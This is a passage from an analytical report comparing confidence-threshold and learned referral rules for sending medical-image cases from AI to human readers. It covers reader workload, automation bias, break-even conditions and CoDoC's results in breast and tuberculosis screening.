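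| Fixed or random rules | 4 | Always or never calls the expert, or calls at random |

No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments, excluding the privileged rules that serve as an upper benchmark. In several environments, calling the expert at random, at a rate tuned in the simulation, beat more sophisticated methods. Simple confidence thresholds clearly outperformed the novelty detector in 10 environments, although the detector is designed to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Thresholds came close to the privileged rules in three environments, including a maze where the agent must cross lava and safe moves differ sharply from dangerous ones.

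On the robot-arm tasks, every threshold scored well below the privileged rules. When the robot had to pack pairs of objects into boxes, the weakest privileged rule scored 0.83 and the best of the other methods scored 0.73. On the other four robot-arm tasks, the gap was at least 20%.

Danesh and colleagues then looked for the cause by replacing one part of each method at a time. First they chose the settings using the real test tasks and the real expert, which for a threshold method means resetting the threshold after the shift. This helped little except in two of the games. Replacing the candidate rules with those of the privileged learner produced large gains in 10 environments. They conclude that the methods rely on too simple a class of rules. A single cut-off on momentary confidence can't express a strategy such as calling the expert early, before a confident mistake leads the agent into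 a dead end.

That diagnosis is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. The privileged rules were more flexible and had trained on the test tasks with the expert, and either advantage could have produced the gains. The network's input also mattered, since privileged rules given the raw scene did better than those given only the novice's internal signals in 15 of the 19 environments.

More importantly, the benchmark doesn't compare thresholds with learned rules trained under the same restrictions. Of the 16 methods without privileged access, 12 are thresholds and four are fixed or random rules. The lack of a consistent winner therefore concerns which score to threshold. Danesh and colleagues leave learned rules without privileged access to future work. They also excluded environments where they couldn't build a good simulation of the test, and their experts were programs, which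 may be more consistent than people.

Coding agents have a related problem when a task description is incomplete and they have to notice that they should ask. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, report that leading models scored 75% to 89% with full information but 4% to 24% when they had to detect the ambiguity themselves. They also report that reinforcement learning can close the gap, so agents can apparently learn when to ask. It is unclear whether that habit would carry over to kinds of ambiguity absent from the training, and the same question arose for learned rejectors with the noisy retinal photographs.

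## Predictability for the people who receive the cases

Whichever rule a hospital uses, the number and kind of cases it refers to human readers can be more or less predictable. The hospital needs to know how many cases to expect so that it can plan staffing. Readers also treat cases differently depending on what kind they expect. A reader who takes a referral to mean "probably diseased" will look at an image differently from one who takes it to mean "probably blurred".

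### How many cases arrive

The number of referrals can change even when the threshold stays the same. Suppose a clinic photographs 1,000 patients a week and 200 of the photographs are blurred. The threshold refers half of the blurred photographs and 5% of the clear ones, so readers get 100 + 40 = 140 cases. If the clinic starts taking more patients with cataracts and 400 photographs are blurred, readers get 200 + 30 = 230 cases, and the blurred share of the queue rises from 71% to 87%. A learned rejector with the same referral rates for blurred and clear photographs would produce the same change.

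Under either rule, the clinic can instead fix the number of referrals by ranking each week's photographs and referring the highest-scoring ones, but then whether a photograph is referred depends on the others that week. One that scores 0.24 might go to a reader in an ordinary week and stay with the model in a week with many blurred images. The clinic also has to wait until the end of the week to know which cases to refer.

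The number of cases is also a poor guide to how long they take to read. In the German PRAIM study, Eisemann and colleagues measured a mean reading time of 39 seconds for mammograms that the software had marked as normal and 67 seconds for the others. If nobody had read the 56.7% marked normal, the radiologists would have saved only about 43% of their reading time. The radiologists could see the label and may have read the normal mammograms faster because of it, so the saving may differ in other programmes.

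*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) estimated the workload for a wildlife project that photographs animals with automatic cameras. Its rule refers 1% of images to humans, or about 1,000 of 109,000 a month. At 10 seconds per image, the paper estimates that this cuts human work from 302 hours to 3. If easy images take only 1 second, as it also estimates, the work falls from about 33 hours to 3.

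### Which cases arrive

When a system refers cases by a threshold on the model's confidence, a referral always means that the model's confidence was low. A reader-aware rejector may instead refer a case only because this reader has done better on similar images, and the reader can't tell which reason applies without an explanation. It may also send different readers different mixes of cases. Neither rule lets a reader predict from an image whether the system will refer it, because the score comes from a neural network.

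Both kinds of rule can also send people a disproportionate share of one kind of case. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) compared three referral rules on the task of detecting a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. The condition appeared in 3.2% of the training images. When the system referred about 10% of all images, a confidence threshold referred 48.3% of the images with a collapsed lung, a jointly trained rejector referred 38.1%, and a rule that compares the model's confidence with an estimate of the human's referred 46%. If the condition were as common in the clinic as in training, it would appear in about 16% of the images referred by the threshold and 12% of those referred by the learned rejector.

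The mix of cases in training can change which cases are referred to people as much as the mix in the clinic can. When Pesenti and colleagues removed images of one kind of galaxy from a training set of telescope photographs, that kind's share of referrals rose from 53.2% to 91.2% with the threshold and from 51.3% to 89.7% with the learned rejector.

### Learning when a model fails

The argument for predictability is that people work better with a system whose errors they can anticipate. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*, where a mental model is a person's idea of when the AI is right or wrong.

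Their experiment was a game in which online workers judged whether objects on a production line were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer each time. The worker could accept it or press a button that always gave the right answer but paid nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16, so accepting was worthwhile only if Marvin was right more than 80% of the time. Workers had no way to learn to spot defects themselves, so they could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed.

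The workers did learn, though slowly. In one game, Marvin failed on every small circle. One worker first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and took about 45 rounds to work out that the colour didn't matter. Scores were higher when Marvin failed on one combination of characteristics, such as red squares, than when it failed on two. Scores also generally fell as the objects had more characteristics.

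It also mattered whether Marvin's errors were confined to one kind of object. When they were, even though it didn't get every such object wrong, more and more workers made the best choice as the game went on. When it was wrong on 85% of that kind and 15% of everything else, the share stayed close to half. The payments may partly explain this. Accepting on the other objects then earned an average of only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, so workers had little reason to learn where Marvin was reliable. The researchers also discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers as likely spam, which probably makes learning look easier than it was.

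A network that reads medical images is closer to the messy version, since it makes some mistakes on nearly every kind of image. The workers also learned the right answer at once, whereas a radiologist usually learns the correct diagnosis much later.

Updating a model can make what its users have learned about its errors out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that a new version should stay compatible with its users' expectations. It measures compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 cases, and its user has learned to correct the other 100. An update fixes 80 of the errors but introduces 50 new ones. The model is now right on 930 cases, but the user still trusts it on the 50 it newly gets wrong, so the team goes from no errors to 50. Bansal and colleagues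 report that updates to a more accurate but incompatible model hurt team performance in earlier experiments.

This favours raising a threshold over retraining a rejector, for readers as well as auditors, because only the retrained rejector can send readers kinds of image they have never had in the queue.

### A simple model is easier to imitate but not to correct

Simplicity alone doesn't give people this ability to anticipate errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some people saw a model that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others saw one that used eight, and only some could see the formula. The models gave the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so only the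 presentation differed.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its formula, although the model was more accurate than they were. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see a formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't.

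A second experiment, with prices closer to the US average, gave the same results. In a third, people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who saw the formula no longer did worse. The fourth tested a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula again did worse without the warning, but the difference essentially disappeared when the warning was shown. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the details of the formula distracted people from the unusual apartment.

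These experiments apply only partly to referral. In both the game and the apartment study, people saw every case together with the model's answer and decided whether to follow it. In a referral system, a radiologist who knows exactly when the model fails can't use that knowledge on an image that isn't referred. The knowledge is more useful to the staff who choose the threshold or check a sample of unreferred cases. A threshold on a network's score is also harder to imitate than the two-feature formula, because a person can compare a score of 0.22 with a threshold of 0.20 but can't compute the score.

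The warning in the fourth experiment is closer to what a referral does, since it tells people to be careful with a particular case.

### When readers know that the model abstained

Many evaluations of referral assume that readers treat a referred case as they would without AI. For example, Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms that the AI marked normal. The programme would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the group without AI. But the calculation reuses readings from radiologists who also saw the normal mammograms, and it assumes they would read the rest the same way if the normal ones were removed.

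Bondi and colleagues tested this assumption with the wildlife images. They used a threshold rule that refers an image when the model's score falls between two cut-offs. They recruited 198 people online and asked each person to judge whether each of 80 referred images contained an animal. They showed no message with 20 of the images. With the others, they showed that the model had deferred, what it had predicted, or both.

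| Information shown with the image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No message | 58.4% |
| Only that the model had deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction, with or without the deferral message | 57.8% |

Telling people that the model had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 points. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people expected a difficult image and concentrated harder, but they didn't record how long people took. Showing the model's prediction lowered accuracy when the prediction was wrong. People who saw only the prediction were then right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% in the other conditions. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites newer work in which biased or overconfident output lowered clinicians' accuracy even after training in AI literacy. A hospital that stores the model's answer on referred cases should therefore probably hide it until the reader has decided.

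Without seeing the model's prediction, the readers were also less accurate on the images it had got wrong (50.5%) than on those it had classified correctly (66.3%). Volunteers had labelled the project's images with 96% accuracy overall, so a hospital that assumed the same accuracy on referred cases would greatly overestimate it. The gap is partly due to the choice of participants and images, as the researchers picked equal numbers of images that the model had got right and wrong.

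Clinicians reacted differently in a later study. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians descriptions of real patients with severe breathing problems. For each patient, they had to decide whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They judged three patients without AI and then six with it. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw all of the model's predictions. For the rest, the researchers replaced the predictions most likely to mislead with the message "the model defers to you". The results for those conditions were:

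| | No AI | Misleading prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Conditions left untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the increase in unnecessary treatments but not the increase in untreated conditions. Clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease, although they had to confirm beforehand that it wasn't one. They may also have thought more about the diseases whose predictions they could still see. The share of untreated conditions was 13 percentage points higher than without AI among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool and 2 points higher among the 78 who had, but the study was too small to test this difference.

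The comparison with no AI is weaker than the comparison between the two groups, because every clinician judged the patients without AI first, and some of the change could come from that order. The study also withheld one prediction while showing others for the same patient, whereas a system that refers a whole mammogram shows none. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so they tested neither a threshold nor a learned rejector.

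### A harder and more lopsided queue

Even without a message, people may notice what kind of cases they are getting. Pesenti and colleagues showed 226 people 150 galaxy photographs each, all referred by a learned rejector, and asked whether each galaxy was smooth. Some people got equal numbers of smooth and non-smooth galaxies, and others got mostly one kind. People with a lopsided set were less accurate on whichever kind they saw most. Based on exploratory analysis, the researchers think that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt their own answers after a long run of the same one.

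The result is surprising because research on visual search has found that people are more likely to miss targets when they are rare, including cancers in mammograms. Referral makes cancers less rare among the images that readers see, so radiologists may find more of them, and reading fewer images may also help, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*. Suppose a model clears 6,000 of 10,000 women, including three whose cancers a radiologist would have found. If the readers find two more cancers than before among the other 4,000, the programme finds one fewer cancer overall instead of three fewer. A hospital can't assume this gain, since Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians missed more after an abstention.

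Nobody appears to have compared readers who receive cases from a threshold with readers who receive them from a learned rejector. Bondi and colleagues used only a threshold, and Pesenti and colleagues' participants saw only a learned rejector's choices. A fair comparison would use the same diagnostic model, readers and referral rate, and vary only the referral rule.

Readers may also lose practice on easy cases under either rule. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a British article, argues that radiologists need to see normal images regularly to stay confident in calling an image normal, and that trainees need them to learn how, but it doesn't measure either effect. Its suggestions include more frequent breaks, teaching lists of normal images, and keeping a random share of normal X-rays in the ordinary worklist. In the clinic with 1,000 photographs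 and 140 referrals a week, referring a random 5% of the other 860 would add 43 cases, which the hospital could also use to check the model's decisions on cases it wouldn't otherwise refer.

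## When a more complex rule is worth having

A learned rejector takes more work to audit, validate and update than a threshold, so a hospital needs to know how many more correct answers it would get by using one. The hospital can work this out from the reader advantage.

### What a better choice of cases is worth

Let r(x) be 1 if a rule refers case x and 0 if the model keeps it. On a kept case, the chance of a correct answer is m(x). On a referred case it is h(x), which equals m(x) plus the reader advantage. Averaging over all cases gives

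system accuracy = average of m(x) + average of r(x) × (h(x) − m(x))

Jitkrittum and colleagues use this identity to prove that two rules give the same accuracy exactly when their second terms are equal. The first term is the accuracy of the model alone, which no referral rule can change. The second term counts the reader advantage only where the rule refers a case, so it equals the referral rate times the mean advantage of the referred cases. If a learned rule and a threshold refer the same share of cases, then

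gain = referral rate × (mean advantage of the learned rule's cases − mean advantage of the threshold's cases)

Suppose both rules refer 30% of cases, and the mean advantage is 0.20 for the learned rule and 0.15 for the threshold. The gain is 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. Here is one way that could come about among 1,000 cases:

| Referred by | Cases | Only the reader was right | Only the model was right | Mean reader advantage |
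|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rules | 200 | 40 | 3 | 0.185 |
| The threshold alone | 100 | 15 | 7 | 0.08 |
| The learned rule alone | 100 | 25 | 2 | 0.23 |

The 200 shared cases don't affect the comparison. All 15 extra correct answers come from the learned rule replacing 100 cases with 100 others, so the mean advantage must be 0.15 higher in the new cases than in the ones they replace. If the two rules shared 270 of their 300 referrals, the mean advantage would have to be 0.50 higher in the 30 new cases, which would be hard for any rejector to achieve.

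The same records give an upper limit on what any rule could achieve. Suppose the reader was right and the model wrong on 80 of the 1,000 cases. A perfect rule would refer exactly those 80. The threshold already gains 55 − 10 = 45 correct answers over the model alone, so a learned rule could add at most 35 more, or 3.5 percentage points. A hospital that stores the model's answer, a reader's answer and the diagnosis for a sample of cases can calculate this limit before it trains a rule. The achievable gain is smaller, because the reader was right on some of the 80 by chance. A reader who is right 90% of the time on every kind of case will often be right where the model is wrong, but no rule could predict which cases those will be.

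Small gains are also hard to measure. On 49 of the swapped cases in the example, either the reader or the model was right, but not both, so chance alone could move the gain of 15 cases by about 14 in either direction. With 4,000 cases and the same proportions, the 95% interval for the gain would run from about 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points.

A rejector doesn't have to be precise everywhere, though. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a wrong referral decision loses only the difference between the reader advantage and the cost of a referral. If a referral costs 0.05 and the advantage on some case is 0.06, leaving that case to the AI loses only 0.01. The rejector mainly needs to decide correctly on cases where the advantage is large, whether positive or negative.

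### How often conditions have to match

Suppose a new reader has different strengths, and the mean advantage on the cases the learned rule refers falls from 0.20 to 0.10, while the threshold's cases stay at 0.15. The learned rule is then 0.30 × 0.05 = 1.5 points worse than the threshold. Its gain in matched conditions is also 1.5 points, so it is worth using only if conditions match more than half the time.

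In general, let G be the gain when conditions match those in training, L the loss when they don't, and p the share of cases read in matched conditions. The learned rule is ahead on average when pG > (1 − p)L, which means

p > L / (G + L)

| Gain when matched (G) | Loss when mismatched (L) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 0.5 points | 25% |
| 1.5 points | 1.5 points | 50% |
| 1.5 points | 4.5 points | 75% |

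In the two-case example at the start of this report, the rejector beat the threshold by 10 points (G) with the reader it was trained on and lost to it by 5 points (L) with the other reader. Its break-even share is therefore one third. If the burden of maintaining the rejector is equivalent to losing K points of accuracy, the share rises to (L + K) / (G + L). When G and L are both 1.5 points and K is 0.5, the share rises from a half to two thirds.

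The learned rule can keep its gain even when a new reader is less accurate than the one in the training records. If the newcomer is 5 points less accurate on every kind of case, the means fall to 0.15 and 0.10, and the learned rule is still 1.5 points ahead. The gain disappears only if the two readers are mismatched, meaning they are strong and weak on different cases.

A mismatch also does much less harm if the hospital notices it. Suppose one radiologist leaves each year and the hospital needs three months to collect enough answers from the replacement. If the old rejector keeps running during those months, the average gain over the year is 0.75 × 1.5 − 0.25 × 1.5, or about 0.75 points. If the hospital switches to a threshold instead, it avoids the loss and the average gain is about 1.1 points. A hospital with a learned rejector therefore has good reason to keep a validated threshold ready.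 The L in the formula then covers only changes that nobody notices, such as a radiologist who tires differently than the training records suggest.

A hospital can estimate L from its own records by training the rejector on all its readers except one, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for each reader. If the rejector beats the threshold for nearly every reader left out, using it with a new reader from a similar background is unlikely to do much harm.

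### A second decider with a speciality

The clearest gains from learned rules come from experiments in which the second decider is good at only some kinds of case. Jitkrittum and colleagues built such a decider for the dog experiment mentioned earlier, where a small network saw each photograph first and referred some to a larger one. They trained the larger network on every available photograph of the 119 kinds of dog and a share of the photographs of 881 other kinds of object, and they varied that share.

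An initial test measured how much room there was to improve on a threshold on the small network's confidence, using a rule that compares both networks' confidence on every photograph. This rule is useless in practice, because the large network has to process every photograph before the system can decide which ones to send it. When the large network had trained on all the photographs, the comparison offered little gain over the threshold. When the large network was a dog specialist, trained on only 4% or 2% of the photographs without dogs, the gain was significant, because the threshold kept referring hard photographs of other objects, on which the specialist did even worse than the small network.

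The pattern was the same for learned rejectors that receive only the small network's output. With a generalist as the second decider, the threshold was highly competitive, but with a specialist the rejectors did better, especially at low referral rates. We would expect the larger advantage at low rates from the identity. Dogs made up about 12% of the classes, so a rule that refers only dogs runs out of good referrals at a rate of about 12%. Beyond that, any rule has to send the specialist photographs of other classes, which the specialist is bad at.

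Jitkrittum and colleagues explain why a learned rejector offers little benefit in the generalist case. A good generalist's confidence approximates the true probability of each answer, which the small network is already trained to estimate. A rejector that uses only the small network's output is unlikely to improve on that estimate without extra information, such as a fresh set of cases. The threshold was also competitive in a test on handwritten digits that paired a deliberately tiny network with a highly accurate one.

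The specialist network was also often confident about photographs it could not classify. A network trained only on dogs can give a high probability to some breed of dog when shown a teapot. A rule based on the specialist's confidence could therefore send it the wrong photographs, so the researchers recommend training the rejector on the probability that the specialist gave to the correct answer. Hospitals would likewise do better to train on whether readers were right than on how sure they felt.

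In a hospital, the nearest equivalent is a chest specialist who covers all kinds of X-ray on a night shift. The gain would depend on how much better that reader is in their strong areas than in their weak ones, and on whether the rejector can recognise those areas from its inputs. In the version of the dog experiment where the rejector overfitted, it couldn't recognise them reliably.

### Cases that nobody can get right

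Learned rules also did better when neither decider could do well on some cases. Jitkrittum and colleagues took a collection of small photographs in 100 classes and gave random labels to the training photographs from 10 or 25 of the classes. Both networks learned from these labels, so neither could do better than chance on those classes. The small network had low confidence on them, so the threshold referred them, although the reader advantage was about zero. The learned rejectors could "give up" on photographs with extremely low confidence and refer others instead, and they were more accurate over a large range of referral rates. The same happened with a collection whose labels were naturally unreliable, with a noise rate of 60%.

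Suppose a clinic refers 300 of every 1,000 cases, and 50 of those are retinal photographs too dark for anyone to read. Replacing them with 50 readable cases on which humans are, on average, 10 percentage points more accurate than the AI would add five correct answers, raising overall accuracy by 0.5 percentage points. But unlike a network in a cascade, a human who receives an unreadable photograph can ask for another. Before a clinic trains a rejector to keep such images away from readers, it should make sure that someone retakes them.

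### A newer comparison on medical images

Soen and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment in May 2026 with medical images as well as everyday photographs. The medical collections included PathMNIST, which has nine classes of colon tissue, and DermaMNIST, which has seven classes of skin lesions. As before, a second network served as the expert. The researchers compared a confidence threshold with several learned rejectors on clean data and under three altered conditions: random labels in some classes, rare classes with few training images, and an expert trained on only 20% of the images outside its speciality (for skin lesions, the speciality was melanoma and ordinary moles).

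On clean data, the methods performed similarly. On altered data, the researchers' own rejector did best or second best and was consistently better than the confidence threshold. The threshold did extremely badly when the expert specialised in melanoma and moles, the setting closest to a real clinic, where a dermatologist may be much better at some lesions than at others.

However, the choice of learned rule mattered a lot. The method of Jitkrittum and colleagues, described in the first section, beat the new rejector on rare classes and on skin lesions with a specialist, but failed badly on colon tissue with a specialist. A version of the new rejector with a different measure of loss also got worse there. Soen and colleagues suggest that the older method failed because it tends to overfit, but that probably isn't the full explanation. The method did well on the skin collection, which had only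 about 1,000 held-out images for training the rejector, while the colon collection had about 10,000. A hospital couldn't have known beforehand which learned rule would fail, so it would have to test each candidate on its own cases.

The new rejector learns to tell apart cases that suit the model from cases that suit the expert. Each training case counts towards "keep" with a weight of exp(−loss / γ), using the model's loss, and towards "refer" with the same formula, using the expert's loss. With γ = 0.5 and a loss of 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, a right answer has a weight of 1 and a wrong answer has a weight of about 0.14. As γ shrinks towards zero, wrong answers drop out altogether. With a squared training loss, the ideal referral score is then

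(h(x) − m(x)) / (h(x) + m(x))

If referrals are free, this score leads to the same decisions as the best possible rule, since both refer a case whenever the reader is better. When referrals are limited, the two can rank cases differently. Suppose the model is right with probability 0.80 on one case and the reader with probability 0.95. The reader's advantage is 0.15 and the score is 0.09. On a harder case, with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.40, the advantage is only 0.10 but the score is 0.14, so ranking by score refers the harder case first and loses accuracy. Soen and colleagues prove that using a different γ for the model and the expert corrects this for any one referral cost. Their main experiments used equal values and other measures of loss, and the rejector still worked well across referral rates.

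These results are limited because the experts were networks and the rejectors learned from held-out images with clean labels, even where the networks' own training labels were wrong. A hospital would have to collect reliable diagnoses for those images. The 11 repeated runs also retrained the rejector but kept the diagnostic model and the expert fixed, so the spread of results understates how much a whole new system might vary.

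### CoDoC, a learned rule that reads one number

A rule can use readers' answers without being a large network. The best-known example in medical imaging is CoDoC, short for Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, and *Nature Medicine* published a later version in July 2023. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, wanted a rule that works with any finished commercial model, because regulation and intellectual property often prevent a hospital from altering one.

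For each past case, CoDoC needs only the model's score between 0 and 1, the reader's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis, not the image. The hospital first sets the model's operating point, the score above which the model classifies a patient as diseased. CoDoC then works in four steps.

1. It sorts the past cases into four groups: sick patients whom the reader caught, sick patients whom the reader missed, healthy patients whom the reader cleared, and healthy patients whom the reader wrongly flagged.
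2. It estimates how the model's scores are distributed within each group, and smooths the four distributions.
3. At each score, it uses them to calculate what the system would gain or lose by referring patients with that score. This is the advantage function.
4. It refers every new patient whose score falls where the advantage is positive. These scores usually form a band, with the model deciding alone on either side.

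The advantage function weighs changes in sensitivity against changes in specificity. Let λ be the weight on sensitivity and 1 − λ the weight on specificity. Below the operating point, the model would clear the patient. Referral then helps with sick patients whom the reader catches and hurts with healthy patients whom the reader wrongly flags:

advantage = λ × (share of all sick patients with this score whom the reader catches) − (1 − λ) × (share of all healthy patients with this score whom the reader flags)

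Above the operating point, the model would flag the patient, so the signs and groups change:

advantage = (1 − λ) × (share of all healthy patients with this score whom the reader clears) − λ × (share of all sick patients with this score whom the reader misses)

Here is an invented example with 200 cancers, 10,000 healthy women, an operating point of 0.40 and equal weights (λ = 0.5).

| Model's score | Model's answer | Reader's answers | Change in sensitivity | Change in specificity | Advantage | Who decides |
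|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 to 0.1 | Healthy | Catches 1 cancer, flags 180 healthy women | +0.5 points | −1.8 points | −0.65 | Model |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | Healthy | Catches 9 cancers, flags 15 healthy women | +4.5 points | −0.15 points | +2.2 | Reader |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | Cancer | Misses 3 cancers, clears 380 healthy women | −1.5 points | +3.8 points | +1.15 | Reader |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | Cancer | Misses 10 cancers, clears 4 healthy women | −5.0 points | +0.04 points | −2.5 | Model |

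CoDoC's rule looks like the threshold rules in earlier sections, with two cut-offs and a referral band between them, but the readers' past answers determine where the band lies. An uncertainty threshold centres its band on the point where the model is least sure, whereas CoDoC can place it anywhere on the scale. If readers are good at catching cancers that the model scores low, the band extends further down.

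### Why the search for two cut-offs was unstable

A simpler way to use the same data is to try every pair of cut-offs on past cases and keep the pair with the best combined result. Dvijotham and colleagues call this threshold search, and an earlier study of breast screening in Germany had used it. They found that it becomes unreliable when the data contain few cancers.

Only cases on which the reader and the model disagree affect the result, and there may be few of them. If no such case scores between 0.12 and 0.21, every lower cut-off in that range gives the same sensitivity and specificity on the past cases, so the search gives no basis for choosing among them. But future patients will have scores in that range, and the choice determines who reads their images. The estimates are also noisy. With 26 cancers, each one accounts for 3.8 percentage points of sensitivity, so a single unusual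 case can shift the best-looking cut-off substantially.

CoDoC avoids the tie with kernel density estimation, a standard technique that replaces each past case with a small bump spread over nearby scores and adds up the bumps. The advantage function becomes a smooth curve that crosses zero at definite points, which are the cut-offs. Too much smoothing would blur real differences. The researchers chose the amount using a separate set of cases.

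The extra step helped only when data were scarce. CoDoC and threshold search gave nearly identical results on the large datasets from tuberculosis screening and British breast screening. On American mammograms, CoDoC did better on new cases when both methods had fewer than 1,000 cases to learn from.

### What CoDoC gained in breast screening

The British test covered 25,856 women at two screening centres in England, 414 of whom had confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. Dvijotham and colleagues used the radiologists' historical opinions to calculate what would have happened if CoDoC had chosen between the AI's answer and the radiologists'.

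| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two radiologists, with a third opinion if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with one radiologist, set for sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| CoDoC with one radiologist, set for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC with two radiologists, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with two radiologists, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

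The most impressive result is in the last row, where the system matched the detection rate of double reading while calling back 41 women per 1,000 instead of 48 and cutting human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. The paper's summary reports a 25% fall in false positives, but the specificities in the table imply a fall of about a fifth, from 3.9% of healthy women to 3.1%.

Some of the other claims depend on the researchers' definition of "equal", which counted one result as no worse than another if it was within 5 percentage points, or about 20 of the 414 cancers. They describe CoDoC with one radiologist, set for specificity, as more accurate than double reading while needing only 15% of one reader's workload. But its sensitivity was 3.2 points lower, which means it missed about 13 more cancers. A screening programme might reasonably consider that system worse.

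On American mammograms from NYU, with a different manufacturer's model, CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, with about half the readings. The model alone had a sensitivity of 86.7% and a specificity of 70.0%. Judging by the percentages, the test probably contained only 30 cancers, so CoDoC caught three more than the model alone.

Dvijotham and colleagues compared CoDoC with readers alone, the model alone, and threshold search, which also uses readers' answers. None of these comparisons measures G, the gain over a threshold that ignores readers. The table shows that combining a model with readers can beat either alone, but a plain uncertainty threshold might have achieved part of that improvement.

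### Tuberculosis, and the limit of rules that read only a score

In Dhaka, Bangladesh, doctors use chest X-rays to decide who needs a laboratory test for tuberculosis. Dvijotham and colleagues used X-rays from 23,954 people at three screening centres, along with radiologists' opinions, laboratory results and scores from five commercial AI products. They fitted CoDoC on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. The radiologists had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 62.4%.

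| Product | Model alone: sensitivity, specificity | With CoDoC: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9%, 65.6% | 90.5%, 68.3% |
| 2 | 89.5%, 62.5% | 89.3%, 64.2% |
| 3 | 89.7%, 62.7% | 89.2%, 67.7% |
| 4 | 91.9%, 67.9% | 90.6%, 70.8% |
| 5 | 92.8%, 69.1% | 91.8%, 71.7% |

The researchers conclude that CoDoC improved on the model alone for products 1 to 3, but not for products 4 and 5. For products 1 to 3, specificity rose by 1.7 to 5.0 points with little change in sensitivity, and a radiologist had to read roughly one X-ray in three or four. For products 4 and 5, specificity also rose, but sensitivity fell by 1.3 and 1.0 points.

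They then tested whether any rule based only on the score could have done better. They allowed up to ten referral bands instead of one and fitted them directly to the test cases. This gives the rule an unfair advantage, so its performance is an upper limit on what the approach can achieve. For products 4 and 5, even this limit was very close to the model's performance alone. At almost every score, the radiologists were on average no better than the model, so referring cases by score could gain little.

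A hospital can run this check with little effort before it buys or builds a referral system. The check doesn't rule out a rejector that takes the image as input, because such a rejector might still identify X-rays that radiologists read better than the model.

### How much data, and whether the band travels

CoDoC's data needs look modest in its publicity. According to Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, training typically takes "just a few hundred examples". The main experiments used many more, because cancers are rare:

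| Setting | Cases for fitting and choosing the rule | Cancers among them |
|---|---|---|
| British screening | 60,755 | 1,198 |
| American community screening | 8,783 | 139 |
| NYU | 7,074 | 26 |

In the British setting, Dvijotham and colleagues used 12,169 cases, including 243 cancers, to set the band and the rest to choose between versions. They also report an improvement at a new site after tuning on only 40 cases. At the cancer rate in the American community data, 40 ordinary cases would usually include at most one cancer, so presumably either these cases included more cancers than usual or the figure counts only cancers.

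The paper used the community data to test a new population. The model had not trained on these women, and its accuracy fell. With a band fitted to local cases, CoDoC reached a sensitivity of 56.9%, compared with 50.0% for the radiologists and 48.3% for the model alone, at a similar specificity. CoDoC found about 12 more of the 174 cancers than the radiologists did, a gain of 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.2).

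The researchers refitted the band for each population, so their result shows that a refitted band works in a new place, but not that the original would have worked there unchanged. Jitkrittum and colleagues and Soen and colleagues likewise fitted and tested each rejector on the same collection of images, although they changed the labels or the class frequencies. These results therefore support learning a rule locally, but provide little evidence about how one fitted rule would perform if a manufacturer shipped it to many hospitals.

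The researchers tested CoDoC, without refitting it, on the radiologists in the British test set whose opinions had not been used to fit the band. It improved sensitivity, specificity or both for each one, by an average of 5.4 points for sensitivity and 0.9 points for specificity. This suggests that L is small for a rule of this kind, which is encouraging for the break-even calculation. A rule with only a band of scores can't learn that one radiologist is good at dense breasts and another at small calcifications, so little of what it has learned stops applying when the radiologist changes. All of these readers worked in the same national programme, though, and the comparison was with the reader alone, not with an uncertainty threshold.

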